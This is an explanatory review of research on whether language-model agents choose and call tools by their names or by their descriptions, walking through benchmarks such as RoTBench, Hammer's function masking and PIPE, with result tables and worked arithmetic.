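# Do AI agents follow a tool's specification or its name?

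## What an agent is told about a tool, and how name and specification can disagree

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model carries out tasks by using tools, which are functions that search the web, query a database, send an email or edit a file. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request, which is known as tool calling or function calling. The software around the model, called the harness, executes the request and returns the result to the model as text. The harness also supplies the model's prompt and tools.

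A model learns about a tool from a short text supplied by the harness, which gives the tool's name, a description and a list of inputs. It also has expectations from training about what a tool with that name usually does. For most tools the description and the expectations agree, so it doesn't matter which one the model relies on. They conflict when a developer picks a careless name, when a new version of a service changes a tool's behaviour but keeps its old name, or when an experimenter mismatches them on purpose, and the model then has to follow one or the other.

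### One tool, from definition to result

Agents get many of their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets separate servers offer tools to an agent. Each server lists its tools on request. Tool names need to be unique only within one server, so an agent connected to two servers may see two different tools named `search`.

Here is a complete definition of an invented weather tool, in the layout of Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026):

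```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Reports temperature and sky in one city at this moment.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "city": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Name of the city, with its country"
      }
    },
    "required": ["city"]
  }
}
```

The whole block is the tool definition. Its last part is the parameter schema, which lists the inputs the tool accepts, their names and types, and which are required. The specification consists of the description, the schema and any further documentation, which is everything, apart from the name, that describes what the tool does and how to call it. The tool's stated semantics are the behaviour given in the specification, which here is reporting one city's current weather.

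Suppose a user asks whether it is raining in Lyon. The harness sends the model the question and the definition. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the company's Claude models receive the definition in the system prompt, the block of instructions that precedes the conversation. The model replies with a call, `{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"city": "Lyon, France"}}`. The harness runs the function and sends back its output, perhaps `{"temperature": 14, "sky": "light rain"}`, and the model tells the user that it is raining. OpenAI's *Function calling* divides the same process into five steps: a request with tools, a call, its execution, a second request with the output, and a final answer or more calls. A long task repeats this loop many times.

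The model never sees the code behind the tool. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, Claude receives only the schema the developer wrote and the result of the call. An agent that doubts a description can try the tool and look at the output, but the call doesn't let it read the function's code.

Much therefore depends on the description, but descriptions vary in detail, and MCP makes the field optional. Anthropic gives developers a good and a poor definition of a tool named `get_stock_price`. The good one specifies the kind of exchange covered, the currency of the price, the questions the tool suits, and the fact that it returns nothing else about the company. The poor one has a seven-word description and a parameter with no explanation. An agent given the poor definition learns hardly more from the description than from the name, and has to fill the gaps from experience. An experiment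 that sets name against specification therefore needs detailed descriptions, because with thin ones, sensible guessing would look like ignoring the specification.

### Where expectations about a name come from

Language models first train on text that includes source code and API documentation. In that text, functions named `get_weather` mostly fetch the weather, and parameters named `timeout` mostly take a number. A model learns these regularities, so it forms expectations about a tool or parameter based on how its name was used in the training data. These expectations are the model's name prior.

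Post-training, the later stage in which a company trains the model for particular kinds of work, also teaches the model what to expect from particular tools. Anthropic publishes fixed schemas for a few common operations, such as running shell commands and editing files, and has optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs with those exact schemas. It tells developers that Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom ones that do the same job. OpenAI has gone further with `apply_patch`, a tool for editing files. According to OpenAI's *Apply Patch*, the developer supplies no input schema because the model already knows how to build the call. The model learned part of the tool's specification in training, and the name is enough for the model to recall it.

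Habits like these can also get in the way. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, a guide to one of the company's earlier coding models, says that when a tool does something unfamiliar, such as searching files by meaning, it can help to make the results look different from those of ordinary text search, so that the model does not fall back "into old habits". But if a dedicated tool replaces a terminal command, the guide recommends keeping its name, arguments and output as close as possible to the command's, since the model trained mainly with a terminal.

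Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, measured priors directly. They gave six models 300 requests without any list of tools and sampled ten answers to each. On average, the most common tool name appeared in a share of 0.61 to 0.78 of the answers, depending on the model. In a companion test, the models got a tool's name but not its schema, and the sets of argument names they made up overlapped with their own most common set by 0.57 to 0.71 on average. The tests measured how consistently the models expected a particular name for a task and particular parameters for a name, but not what they thought the tool would do.

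When the available tools matched these preferences, error rates stayed low however strong the preference was. When Qi and colleagues replaced the preferred tool with an equivalent one that had a different name and a rewritten description, errors rose steadily with the strength of the preference. The new name was accurate, so the conflict was between the name a model expected and the name it found, rather than between a tool's name and its description.

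### Three decisions in which a prior can win

An agent makes three decisions about a tool, and it may rely on the description for one and the name for another.

*Hammer* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2024), a paper on small function-calling models, describes a model trained on examples in which a function named `fetch_data` reads from a user database. If the model is later given a function with the same name that retrieves data from an external service, it may call that function for a database request because the name matches.

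The agent also has to fill in the parameters. Lin and colleagues give the example of `timeout`, which takes a whole number of seconds in one setting and a string such as "10s" in another. A model that keeps using the old format picks the right tool but calls it incorrectly. This error is easy to catch because the types differ, so a schema check can reject the call. If the unit had changed from seconds to milliseconds instead, the call would go through with a timeout a thousandth of the intended length.

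The agent's last decision is what effect to expect. For example, a tool named `archive_record` might have a description stating that it permanently erases the record. An agent can select the tool, fill in the record number correctly and then assure the user that the record is safe in the archive. The agent's plan is wrong even though the call is correctly formatted. Of the three kinds of mistake, this is the most likely to cause data loss.

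Tests of tool use mostly score the first two. *RoTBench* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark with deliberately damaged tool names, scores a model's first use of a tool in three stages: tool selection, parameter identification and content filling. A model that picks the wrong tool scores zero on the later stages, so a fall in the parameter score may only reflect a bad choice of tool. An agent's expectations about a tool's effects show up in what it does next, so an experimenter who wants to observe them needs a task with several steps.

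### Five ways to pull name and specification apart

Now the agent also has a second tool, `get_forecast`, which is described as returning the outlook for the coming week. The user still wants to know whether it is raining in Lyon right now, so `get_weather` is the right choice. Researchers have changed definitions like these in five ways, and not all of the results address the same question.

The mildest way to change a tool's name is to use a synonym, such as `fetch_conditions` for `get_weather`. The new name still describes the tool, so an agent that understands either the name or the description should still be able to use it. If accuracy falls, the agent depended on the exact wording it knew. The PIPE test in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses synonyms in one half and meaningless symbols in the other.

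An uninformative name is a neutral or random label that suggests nothing about a tool's behaviour. In *One Task, Many Interfaces*, Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) change `forecast(city, date)` to `function_01(arg_01, arg_02)`, while Lin and colleagues use random strings. The descriptions stay the same. If accuracy drops, the agent had been getting some of its information from the original name. The drop cannot show that the agent would believe a name over a conflicting description, because an uninformative name doesn't conflict with anything. Many papers report such a drop as evidence that models ignore descriptions, but this design cannot establish that.

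A misleading name suggests a behaviour other than the one the specification states. For example, the current-weather tool might be named `get_exchange_rate` but keep its original description. If an agent that needs the weather doesn't call the tool, it probably followed the name, although it may instead have skimmed the list for something about weather and overlooked the tool.

Swapping names between tools gives a cleaner test. Suppose the current-weather tool becomes `get_forecast` and the weekly outlook becomes `get_weather`, while both descriptions remain correct. When asked for the current weather, an agent that goes by the name will call the weekly tool, and an experimenter can count that predictable error separately from random ones. Ye and colleagues do this on a larger scale by shuffling every tool name in the environment. The shuffled names appear in their benchmark's "Heavy" level,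 while its "Medium" level mixes random strings with names spelled backwards, which a capable model might read in reverse. At both levels, half of the test cases alter parameters and leave the tool names intact, so the score for a whole level doesn't isolate the effect of renaming tools.

In the remaining design, the familiar name stays but the behaviour or call format changes, as with `fetch_data` and `timeout`. Such differences are also common outside experiments. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, counted 78 different parameter sets among 169 tools named `send_email`. Selecting the tool is often easy because the name still suits the request, but the design can show how agents set parameters and what effects they expect.

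All five assume the specification is true, which gives the experimenter a right answer to score against. Outside experiments, a tool's specification can be out of date while its name is still accurate.

### Why ordinary benchmarks cannot settle the question

Tool names in an ordinary benchmark are accurate, so an agent that reads the descriptions makes the same calls as one that only recognises the names. The two also earn the same reward in training, as Tajdini and colleagues point out, so the training objective does not favour reading the descriptions.

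A small calculation makes the point. It is an illustration with invented numbers and describes no real model. An agent chooses between two tools, one right and one wrong. Each tool scores *a* points if its name matches the request and *b* points if its description does. With *d* for the right tool's score minus the wrong tool's, the agent picks the right one with probability

sigmoid(*d*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)).

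When names are accurate, the right tool matches on both counts and the wrong one on neither, so *d* = *a* + *b*. With uninformative names only the description counts and *d* = *b*. With swapped names the wrong tool collects the points for the name, and *d* = *b* − *a*. Compare an agent that leans on names (*a* = 3, *b* = 1) with one that leans on descriptions (*a* = 1, *b* = 3):

| Names in the test | *d* | Leans on names (3, 1) | Leans on descriptions (1, 3) |
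|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | *a* + *b* | 98% | 98% |
| Uninformative | *b* | 73% | 95% |
| Swapped | *b* − *a* | 12% | 88% |

When names are accurate, the name-leaning and description-leaning agents perform identically, as does any other agent whose weights add up to four. Uninformative names separate them, but the name-leaning agent still chooses correctly about three times in four, so a reader who saw only that row might conclude that it reads descriptions fairly well. Swapping the names shows that it relies more on names. The description-leaning agent loses accuracy under the swap too, by ten points, so a loss alone does not prove that an agent relies mainly on names. In a choice between two tools, accuracy below 50% under swapped names means that the name outweighs the description.

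The third row is needed because the first two fix *a* and *b* only if the weights stay the same when the names change, and in a real agent they may not. A model given the name `function_01` has every reason to study the description, while a model given a familiar and plausible name may rely on the name alone. The weight on descriptions would then be higher in the test without conflict than in the test with it, and only running the swap can show whether this happens.

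### Three views

Lin and colleagues argue that models rely on function and parameter names even when the descriptions contain everything they need. Gu and colleagues attribute this habit to narrow training, in which a model imitates recorded runs on one fixed set of tools and comes to rely on the names it saw there. A third view is that familiar names are useful evidence about what a tool does, and that developers should choose names that fit what the model learned in pretraining. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) puts this view into practice.

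## The view that agents go by the name

The strong form of this view is that a model chooses and calls a tool by its name and largely ignores the description, so a misleading name will make it choose the wrong tool. The weaker form is only that models do better with familiar names. Researchers began arguing for the strong form in 2024, but much of their evidence fits the weaker form equally well.

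### RoTBench and the shuffled names

In January 2024, Ye and colleagues reported that models understand tools mainly through the names of tools and parameters. They therefore built their benchmark around damaged names rather than damaged descriptions.

The benchmark has 105 user requests and 568 tools. Ye and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and four open models trained for tool use, with 7 or 13 billion parameters each. Three university students did the same tasks with the same documentation. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each chose the right tool.

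| Level | Change to the names | GPT-4 | Average of six models | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 80.0 | 70.2 | 88.6 |
| Slight | Letters added, dropped or replaced | 77.1 | 64.8 | 88.6 |
| Medium | Names reversed or turned into random strings | 84.3 | 66.0 | 88.6 |
| Heavy | Tool names shuffled among the tools, or parameters added and their names shuffled | 60.0 | 52.1 | 85.7 |
| Union | One kind of damage to tool names and one to parameters | 58.1 | 49.8 | 85.7 |

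At the heavy level, GPT-4 lost 20 percentage points and the students lost 3. Shuffling tool names probably has a larger effect than this, because half of the heavy cases change only the parameters, and Ye and colleagues found that parameter noise hardly affected the choice of tool. If GPT-4 chose correctly in 80% of the parameter-only cases, as it did on clean lists, it chose correctly in only about 40% of the cases with shuffled tool names. The same arithmetic gives about 34% for the average model and 83% for the students, who could evidently choose from the descriptions.

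This is the best early evidence for the strong form, since a shuffled name points towards a wrong tool. But the scoring gives zero for any wrong tool, so it doesn't distinguish a model that chose the tool with the fitting name from one that was confused by a list that made no sense.

GPT-4's good score at the medium level is weak evidence that it coped well with meaningless names. Only half of the cases at that level alter tool names, and those cases alter the names of only half of the tools. Half of the altered names are spelled backwards, and the rest are random strings, so the right tool had a random string for a name in about one case in eight.

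At the slight level, models sometimes chose the right tool but miscopied its name because they were used to ordinary names. Asked to guess the ages of three people, GPT-3.5-turbo chose a tool named `predOict_aTge` but wrote `predict_age` in its call, which failed because no tool had that name. Ye and colleagues attribute 34% of GPT-3.5-turbo's tool-selection errors at this level, and 29% of GPT-4's, to such corrections. A benchmark that counts them as selection errors overstates how often models choose the wrong tool.

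Most of the drop in scores at the heavy level occurs when the model chooses a tool. GPT-4's score fell from 80.0 on clean lists to 60.0 on heavy ones for choosing the tool, from 52.4 to 32.9 for identifying its parameters, and from 40.0 to 25.2 for filling them in. Because each score includes the failures of the stage before, the later stages should be judged only on the cases that reached them. Once GPT-4 had the right tool, it identified the parameters correctly 65% of the time on clean lists and 55% on heavy ones. Once it had the right parameters too, it filled in the values correctly about 76% of the time on both.

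Worked examples did not solve the problem. When Ye and colleagues showed GPT-4 two completed rounds of a task before scoring it on the third, its average score rose by 23 points, but its scores varied more across the five levels than without the examples.

### Hammer and function masking

In October 2024 Lin and colleagues made the argument in more detail. They compared three function-calling models on five benchmarks, and Salesforce's xLAM-7B came first on three and last on the other two. They argued that such models do well when the names in a benchmark resemble those in their training data.

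Lin and colleagues describe three ways in which names mislead a model. It may call the wrong function because the name is familiar, as with `fetch_data`. A familiar parameter name, such as `timeout`, can lead it to use a format it learned earlier. A small model trained on names like `get_weather` may also become less confident when it meets `GetWeather`. They add that names are too short to convey much about what a function does. A function named `parse_data` might parse JSON in one program and CSV files in another.

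Lin and colleagues tested the idea on xLAM-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, using Seal-Tools, a benchmark of automatically generated tools. They replaced all the function and parameter names with random strings but kept the descriptions, which contained everything the model needed. Performance fell significantly, and they concluded that the model relied too heavily on names.

Like any test with uninformative names, this one shows only that informative names had helped the model. Salesforce had also fine-tuned the model on function calls, so its reliance on names may come from that training, as Gu and colleagues would expect, and may not be common to language models in general.

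Lin and colleagues' remedy, function masking, hides the names during training. Take a training example in which the user asks about the weather in Lyon and the right answer is `get_weather(city="Lyon")`. Masking changes it in four steps:

1. It replaces each function name in the tool list with a random string, so `get_weather` might become `q7Xd`.
2. It does the same to parameter names, so `city` might become `m2Rk`.
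3. It randomises any default values and adds them to the parameter descriptions.
4. It rewrites the right answer to match, here as `q7Xd(m2Rk="Lyon")`.

When a tool's name is a random string, a model can't rely on remembering which names went with which requests. It has to match the request to the description and then copy the label beside it. Lin and colleagues trained their Hammer models this way, and Hammer's performance dropped much less than xLAM-1B's in the random-string test.

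Hammer also did better on ordinary benchmarks, where names are accurate. The fairest comparison is between xLAM-7B and a same-sized version of Hammer, since both were built on DeepSeek-Coder models and trained on the same 60,000 examples. Across five benchmarks, xLAM-7B averaged 72.6 for choosing the right function, and the Hammer version averaged 85.4. On Nexus Raven, xLAM-7B's weakest benchmark, the scores were 54.1 and 93.8. Masking may not explain all of the improvement, because Lin and colleagues also added 7,500 training examples in which no function suited the request and the right answer was to call nothing.

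Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Seal-Tools several times, masking a different share of the examples each time. Masking a large share improved the model's results on API-Bank, a benchmark it had not trained on, but slowed its progress on Seal-Tools. Names are a quick and reliable guide within one collection of tools, so a model that can't use them learns more slowly, but they become less reliable when the collection changes.

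### RoTBench again in 2026

The original RoTBench has no version in which every tool name is meaningless, so it can't separate the harm done by a wrong name from the harm of losing a helpful one. Tajdini and colleagues added such a version in October 2026. They gave each tool a neutral label such as `function_01` before applying the benchmark's noise, so the heavy level shuffled labels that meant nothing. Every request appeared once with the original names and once with neutral ones, so the results can be compared request by request.

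The table shows the percentage of calls with the right tool, parameters and values. The first two models are as their developer released them. Tajdini and colleagues trained the third further, rewarding it for making consistent choices when tool lists were presented differently.

| Model | Clean, original names | Clean, neutral names | Heavy, original names | Heavy, neutral names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
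| Qwen2.5-3B | 39.0 | 33.3 | 21.4 | 31.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 53.3 | 42.9 | 32.9 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, further trained | 57.1 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 47.6 |

Removing the names lowered each model's score by 6 to 10 points on clean lists, but raised the two released models' scores by about 10 points on heavy lists. The shuffled names were drawing these two models away from tools they could otherwise have identified from the descriptions, since removing names that merely gave less information could not have produced that gain.

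As before, only half of the heavy cases shuffle tool names. In the other half, the original names are accurate, so removing them should not help. If it doesn't, the gain among the shuffled cases was at least 20 points for both released models. But the samples are small, with 105 items at the clean level and 210 at the heavy level. The 95% confidence intervals extend 9 or 10 points either side of most clean scores and 5 to 7 points either side of the heavy ones. The 9B model's gain of 0.9 points is indistinguishable from zero.

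The rerun also gives a reason to distrust tests with random strings. With neutral names, Qwen3.5-4B scored 42.9% on clean lists but 26.7% at the medium level. Reversing or scrambling `function_01` removes no information about the tool, so lost meaning cannot explain a drop in those cases. Some of the drop may come from the half of the cases that damage parameter names, which the neutral labels had left unchanged. The rest would have to come from the strings themselves, which are awkward to copy. Qwen2.5-3B showed almost no such drop.

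### Changing one part of the definition at a time

Qi and colleagues separated the parts of a tool definition more thoroughly. They took about 1,000 requests from two benchmarks and prepared six versions of the tool list for each request. Every list had at most ten tools and included the right one. Two of the researchers checked the changes by hand. The table uses one of their examples, a tool for sending email, and gives error rates for three of the models.

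| What changes | Example | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | `send_email` | 22.7% | 19.4% | 3.9% |
| Tool name | `msg_dispatch` | 50.4% | 47.5% | 19.6% |
| Description | Same name, with technical wording about SMTP, an email protocol | 31.5% | 29.3% | 9.1% |
| Similar tools added | `send_email_template`, `email_draft_manager` | 38.0% | 36.0% | 13.6% |
| Parameter names | `recipient` becomes `target_addr` | 46.1% | 43.4% | 20.2% |
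| Name, description and parameters | `notify_relay`, with new wording and parameters | 59.6% | 56.8% | 28.4% |

The first four rows count errors in choosing the tool. The last two also count errors in the arguments, so their totals are not comparable with the rest.

Changing a tool's name did about three times as much harm as changing its description in all three models. Qi and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, where the ratio ranged from 3.3 to 4.2. The renamed email tool's description still stated plainly that it sends an email. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, small models likewise gained more from better-fitting names than from clearer descriptions. In *When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (2026), merely claiming more authority in a description did not change the choice of any of five models, while the effect of an exactly matching name varied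 by model.

The three-to-one ratio needs careful interpretation because the name and description changes were not equally drastic. Qi and colleagues required a new name to share no content word with the old one, while a new description had to cover the same function. There is no common scale for comparing the difference between `send_email` and `msg_dispatch` with the difference between the plain and SMTP wordings.

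The way errors are counted is a bigger problem. A model makes a selection error if it picks the wrong tool from the list or calls a tool that isn't there. In the email example, the only other tool on the list searches for recipes, so a model that fails has probably written `send_email` out of habit, much as GPT-3.5-turbo wrote `predict_age`. Qi and colleagues illustrate their paper with this kind of call to an old name. In practice a harness would reject the call and the model could look at the list again, but this test allows no second attempt. The error rates are therefore good evidence that models have strong habits about names, but weaker evidence that they misjudge what the tools do.

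None of the six versions gives a tool a name that contradicts its description. The new names are obscure but accurate. The added tools' names are the most likely to mislead, since they resemble the familiar one, but they are accurate too. The added tools' descriptions also partly overlap with the right tool's, so a model could confuse the tools even if it read the descriptions in full.

Renaming parameters had a narrower effect. When Llama-3.1-8B chose the right tool, its rate of argument errors rose from 12.4% to 26.8%. Its rate of choosing the wrong tool, calculated from the published totals, rose only from 22.7% to about 26%. Tool names therefore mostly affect which tool an agent chooses, while parameter names mostly affect whether it calls that tool correctly.

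Qi and colleagues found a steep link between errors and the strength of a model's preference for a tool. After they renamed the preferred tool, Llama-3.1-8B's error rate was 18% in the fifth of requests with the weakest preference and 79% in the fifth with the strongest. When the list contained the tool under its expected name, the rate stayed near 5% in every fifth. Difficulty alone would not produce this pattern, since the requests with strong preferences were easy when the expected name was present.

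Qi and colleagues tested whether the new names caused trouble simply by being unfamiliar. They used a classifier that reads a model's internal activations and scores, from 0 to 1, how strongly a tool list conflicts with the model's preference. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average score was 0.24 when the list had the preferred name, 0.41 when it had a new but recognisable name, such as `retrieve_weather_data` for a weather tool, and 0.81 when it had an equally new but obscure one, such as `geo_obs_historical`. Unfamiliarity contributes to the increase, but most of it depends on whether the model can recognise the tool from its name. The test covers only activations, and Qi and colleagues did not report error rates for the recognisable names.

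### Newer models, and lists with no names at all

The problem has shrunk since the models of 2024, which were small or are now old. GPT-6.1 Sol chose the wrong tool after a renaming less than half as often as Llama-3.1-8B did. But renaming still multiplied its errors by five, from a much lower starting rate than Llama-3.1-8B's. Qi and colleagues ran it and the other three recent models without their thinking mode, in which a model reasons in writing before it answers, so the figures may overstate the errors of an agent that thinks first.

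A second result from Tajdini and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the strong form of this view. They replaced every tool and parameter name with a neutral label in 2,501 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used benchmark. Qwen3.5-4B, with thinking switched on, made a fully correct call in 84.2% of the tasks with the original names and 82.0% with the neutral labels. Qwen2.5-3B, which has no thinking mode, fell from 63.7% to 61.5%. About 1,000 of the tasks offer only one function and so involve no choice of tool. Even if the entire drop came from the other tasks, it would average less than four points on them, far less than if the models had chosen tools largely by name.

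Qi and colleagues drew many of their requests from the same benchmark, and there renaming a single tool lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score by 28 points. The two experiments used different models and scoring, but the main reason their results differ may be the names in the tool list. Tajdini and colleagues removed the meaning from every name, so a model could choose only by description. Qi and colleagues gave only the right tool an obscure name and left the other tools with ordinary ones. If so, even a model of three billion parameters can choose by description when it has to, but familiar names lead it to stop doing so.

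## The view that narrow training creates the habit

According to this view, a general-purpose model mostly follows a tool's specification, but stops doing so after further training on one fixed interface. This training is usually trajectory fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a stronger agent's recorded runs. Suppose the runs come from a shopping website with two tools, `search` and `click`. Every run uses those names, so the model can learn to reproduce the runs without using the instructions that list the tools. If the site's developer then renames `click` to `press`, the model may still write `click`.

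Gu and colleagues argued for this view in February 2026. They say fine-tuning can raise a benchmark score either by teaching the model what the tools do or by teaching it an interface shortcut, which depends on the wording of the training interface.

### How PIPE changes the names

Gu and colleagues built PIPE (Perturb Interface Protocol for Evaluation) to separate real learning from shortcuts. PIPE is a layer of software between the agent and its environment that replaces the tool names in everything the agent reads. When the agent calls a tool by its new name, PIPE translates the name back into the old one and passes the call on, so the tasks and the effects of each action stay the same. If the agent uses an old name, PIPE rejects the call and returns an error.

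Each environment comes in three versions. In one shopping environment, `click` keeps its name in the first version, becomes `press` in the synonym version and becomes `z2` in the symbol version. Several reviewers checked that the synonyms preserved the original meaning and the task's difficulty. PIPE does not swap names between tools, though other researchers have tried that on one of the same models.

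The descriptions should still make sense after both changes, but the symbols sometimes make them harder to understand. In TextCraft, a crafting game, "inventory" is both an action name and an ordinary word in the instructions. PIPE replaces it in both places, so the agent reads that it can "look-up the game z2 by z2". In such cases, a lower score under symbols may partly reflect worse instructions.

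The test covers 16 environments, six from the AgentBench benchmark and ten from another, AgentGym. They include ALFWorld (household chores done by typing commands), SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory), WebShop (a simulated online shop), databases and word games.

### Scores with the new names

For AgentBench, Gu and colleagues compared three general OpenAI models with four models fine-tuned on recorded runs from the benchmark. Three of these belong to the AgentLM family, which other researchers had built from Meta's Llama 2. The fourth, Agent-FLAN, comes from a project that set out to avoid overfitting to one format. The differences were largest on WebShop:

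| Model | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3 | 44.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.25 |
| AgentLM-7B | 55.2 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| AgentLM-14B | 61.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| AgentLM-70B | 50.2 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| Agent-FLAN | 46.1 | 13.6 | 0.0 |

All three AgentLM models beat the general models on the ordinary shopping benchmark, which uses the original action names, but they could hardly do the tasks at all when two actions were renamed with synonyms. Their losses in the other AgentBench environments were mostly smaller, although AgentLM-70B's score fell from 42 to 2 on the database tasks with synonyms.

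However, the AgentBench comparison doesn't include Llama 2 before the fine-tuning. The AgentLM models differ from GPT-3.5 in much more than their training on recorded runs, and Llama 2 without that training might also have performed badly with new names.

The AgentGym experiment fills this gap. Gu and colleagues took two Qwen3 and two Gemma 3 models, tested them, fine-tuned them on AgentGym's own collection of recorded runs and tested them again. These are the scores of Qwen3-8B in five of the ten environments:

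| Environment | Before: original | Before: synonyms | Before: symbols | After: original | After: synonyms | After: symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 46.0 | 47.0 | 52.0 | 51.0 | 36.5 | 37.5 |
| SciWorld | 60.1 | 55.3 | 50.8 | 86.2 | 67.1 | 59.5 |
| WebShop | 10.8 | 13.3 | 14.6 | 86.4 | 80.4 | 84.7 |
| Maze | 80.0 | 64.0 | 72.0 | 16.0 | 28.0 | 24.0 |
| Wordle | 88.0 | 88.0 | 96.0 | 20.0 | 12.0 | 4.0 |

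The ALFWorld results fit this view best. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B did as well with new names as with the original ones. Fine-tuning raised its score by 5 points with the original names but lowered it by 10 to 15 points with the new ones.

On SciWorld, fine-tuning added 26 points with the original names, 12 with synonyms and 9 with symbols, so between a third and a half of the improvement carried over when the names changed. On WebShop, nearly all of it did. Qwen3-8B evidently learned how to shop from the recorded runs and could still do so after `click` was renamed `press`.

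Averaged over all ten environments, the four models scored 1 to 3 points lower with new names before fine-tuning and 4 to 11 points lower after it. Much of this difference comes from ALFWorld and SciWorld. Without those two, Qwen3-8B loses an average of only 0.3 points after fine-tuning, less than it lost before. The other three models still lose 3 to 6 points more after fine-tuning than before it. Four of the remaining environments have only 20 or 25 tasks each, so a single task changes a score by 4 or 5 points.

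The small losses before fine-tuning support the first half of the view, that general models mostly follow the specification. Qwen3.5-9B lost far more in Qi and colleagues' renaming test, perhaps partly because the test allowed only one attempt. In PIPE's longer tasks, an agent that writes an old name gets an error and can try again, so it loses a step rather than the whole task if it corrects the name.

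### GPT-5-mini's collapse

GPT-5-mini's results are hard to explain if narrow training creates the habit. On AgentBench's WebShop, it scored 36.2 with the original names and 34.2 with synonyms, but only 1.25 with symbols. OpenAI isn't publicly known to have fine-tuned it on runs from this environment. The symbol instructions must have been usable, because GPT-3.5 scored 50.5 with them.

GPT-5-mini's score also fell sharply on AgentGym's own version of WebShop, from 21.9 to 6.7 with synonyms and 7.3 with symbols. Gu and colleagues counted its calls to the old names there and found almost none, so it lost most of its score without showing the habit that PIPE is meant to detect. Because a drop in score can have other causes, counts of old-name calls are better evidence of a habit than scores are.

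### Agents that keep using the old names

Those counts strongly support the theory. In SciWorld, Qwen3-8B made 0.01 old-name calls per task with synonyms before fine-tuning and 3.69 after. With symbols, the number rose from 0.00 to 6.70. Gemma3-4B's rose from 0.15 to 13.22 with synonyms. The increases were smaller in ALFWorld, but in Maze and Wordle none of the models used an old name.

Gu and colleagues also describe individual runs. In one, a fine-tuned agent has to buy a men's dress shirt, and its instructions list two valid actions, `find` and `press`. It writes `click[delft]` to choose an option. The environment rejects the call and gives `press` as the replacement, but the agent then writes `click[xx-large]`. In another run, the agent has to inspect a CD under a desk lamp. It writes `go to desk 1` and receives an error with the correct phrase, `navigate to`, but then writes `go to drawer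 1`.

These agents had the right name in their instructions and again in the error message, so a lack of information can't explain what they did. Both new names were also clear. An agent that read either text and acted on it would have lost one step.

General models have such habits too. In SQLGym, an environment for database questions, the renamed item is the label that programmers usually put at the start of a block of SQL code. In the symbol version, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini still wrote the usual label about once per task, although neither had trained on SQLGym's recorded runs. The label is extremely common in public text and code, so models can learn to use it without narrow training.

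### Interface Reliance

An agent might fail under new names because it prefers the old ones or because the new ones confuse it. To measure preference directly, Gu and colleagues gave agents two valid names for each action, the original and a synonym, which both had the same effect. The researchers ran every task twice, once with the original names listed first and once with the synonyms first, to cancel out any preference for whichever came first.

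The resulting measure is called Interface Reliance (IR). For an environment with *K* tasks, let *o*ₖ be the number of times the agent uses original names in task *k*, and *s*ₖ the number of times it uses synonyms. Then

IR = exp( (1/*K*) Σ ln[ (*o*ₖ + α) / (*s*ₖ + α) ] ),

where α is a small constant, normally 1, that prevents division by zero. A value of 1 means no preference overall. Higher values mean a preference for the original names and lower values a preference for the synonyms.

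If an agent makes one call in its first task, using a synonym, and twenty calls in its second, all with original names, the ratios are (0 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.5 and (20 + 1)/(0 + 1) = 21. Their ordinary average is 10.75, almost all of it from the second task. IR instead uses the geometric mean, √(0.5 × 21), or about 3.2. GPT-3.5 had many tasks of both kinds in BabyAI, a simple grid world, because an agent that starts with one set of names tends to stay with it.

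Taking logarithms reduces the influence of long tasks but doesn't remove it. An agent that uses only original names scores 2 in a task with one call and 21 in a task with twenty. The measure is therefore better for comparing a model before and after training in one environment than for comparing environments whose tasks differ in length.

In SciWorld, fine-tuning raised IR from 0.53 to 2.65 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.88 to 7.69 for Gemma3-4B. Before fine-tuning, both models slightly preferred the synonyms. Afterwards, they clearly preferred the names used in the recorded runs. In Wordle, IR stayed close to 1 for all four models.

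The AgentBench results are harder to interpret. The mid-sized AgentLM model has the highest IR of all, 15.5 in ALFWorld, but in AgentBench's version of that environment PIPE renames only the labels THOUGHT and ACTION, which mark the parts of a reply. The figure therefore reflects a strong habit about reply format, not about tool names. On WebShop, the same model had the largest score drop in the study, but PIPE measured no preference for the old names (an IR of 1.00). The model may have used both sets of names equally, or it may have made hardly any valid calls, since a task with no calls of either kind also has a ratio of 1.

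GPT-3.5 had an IR of 2.72 in an environment for operating a computer, where one of the choices was between `bash`, the usual name of a command shell, and `exec`. This looks like an ordinary prior about tool names, learned in general training.

### When fine-tuning produces the habit

Gu and colleagues suggest that the habit forms when a model has to learn many tools from too few examples. SciWorld has 26 actions and 2,120 recorded runs, while SQLGym has one action and 3,000 runs. On SQLGym, the fine-tuned models lost little or no performance when names were changed. Gu and colleagues argue that with so few actions, a model gets enough practice to learn what each one does. They recommend breaking long recorded runs into simpler ones that each focus on one tool.

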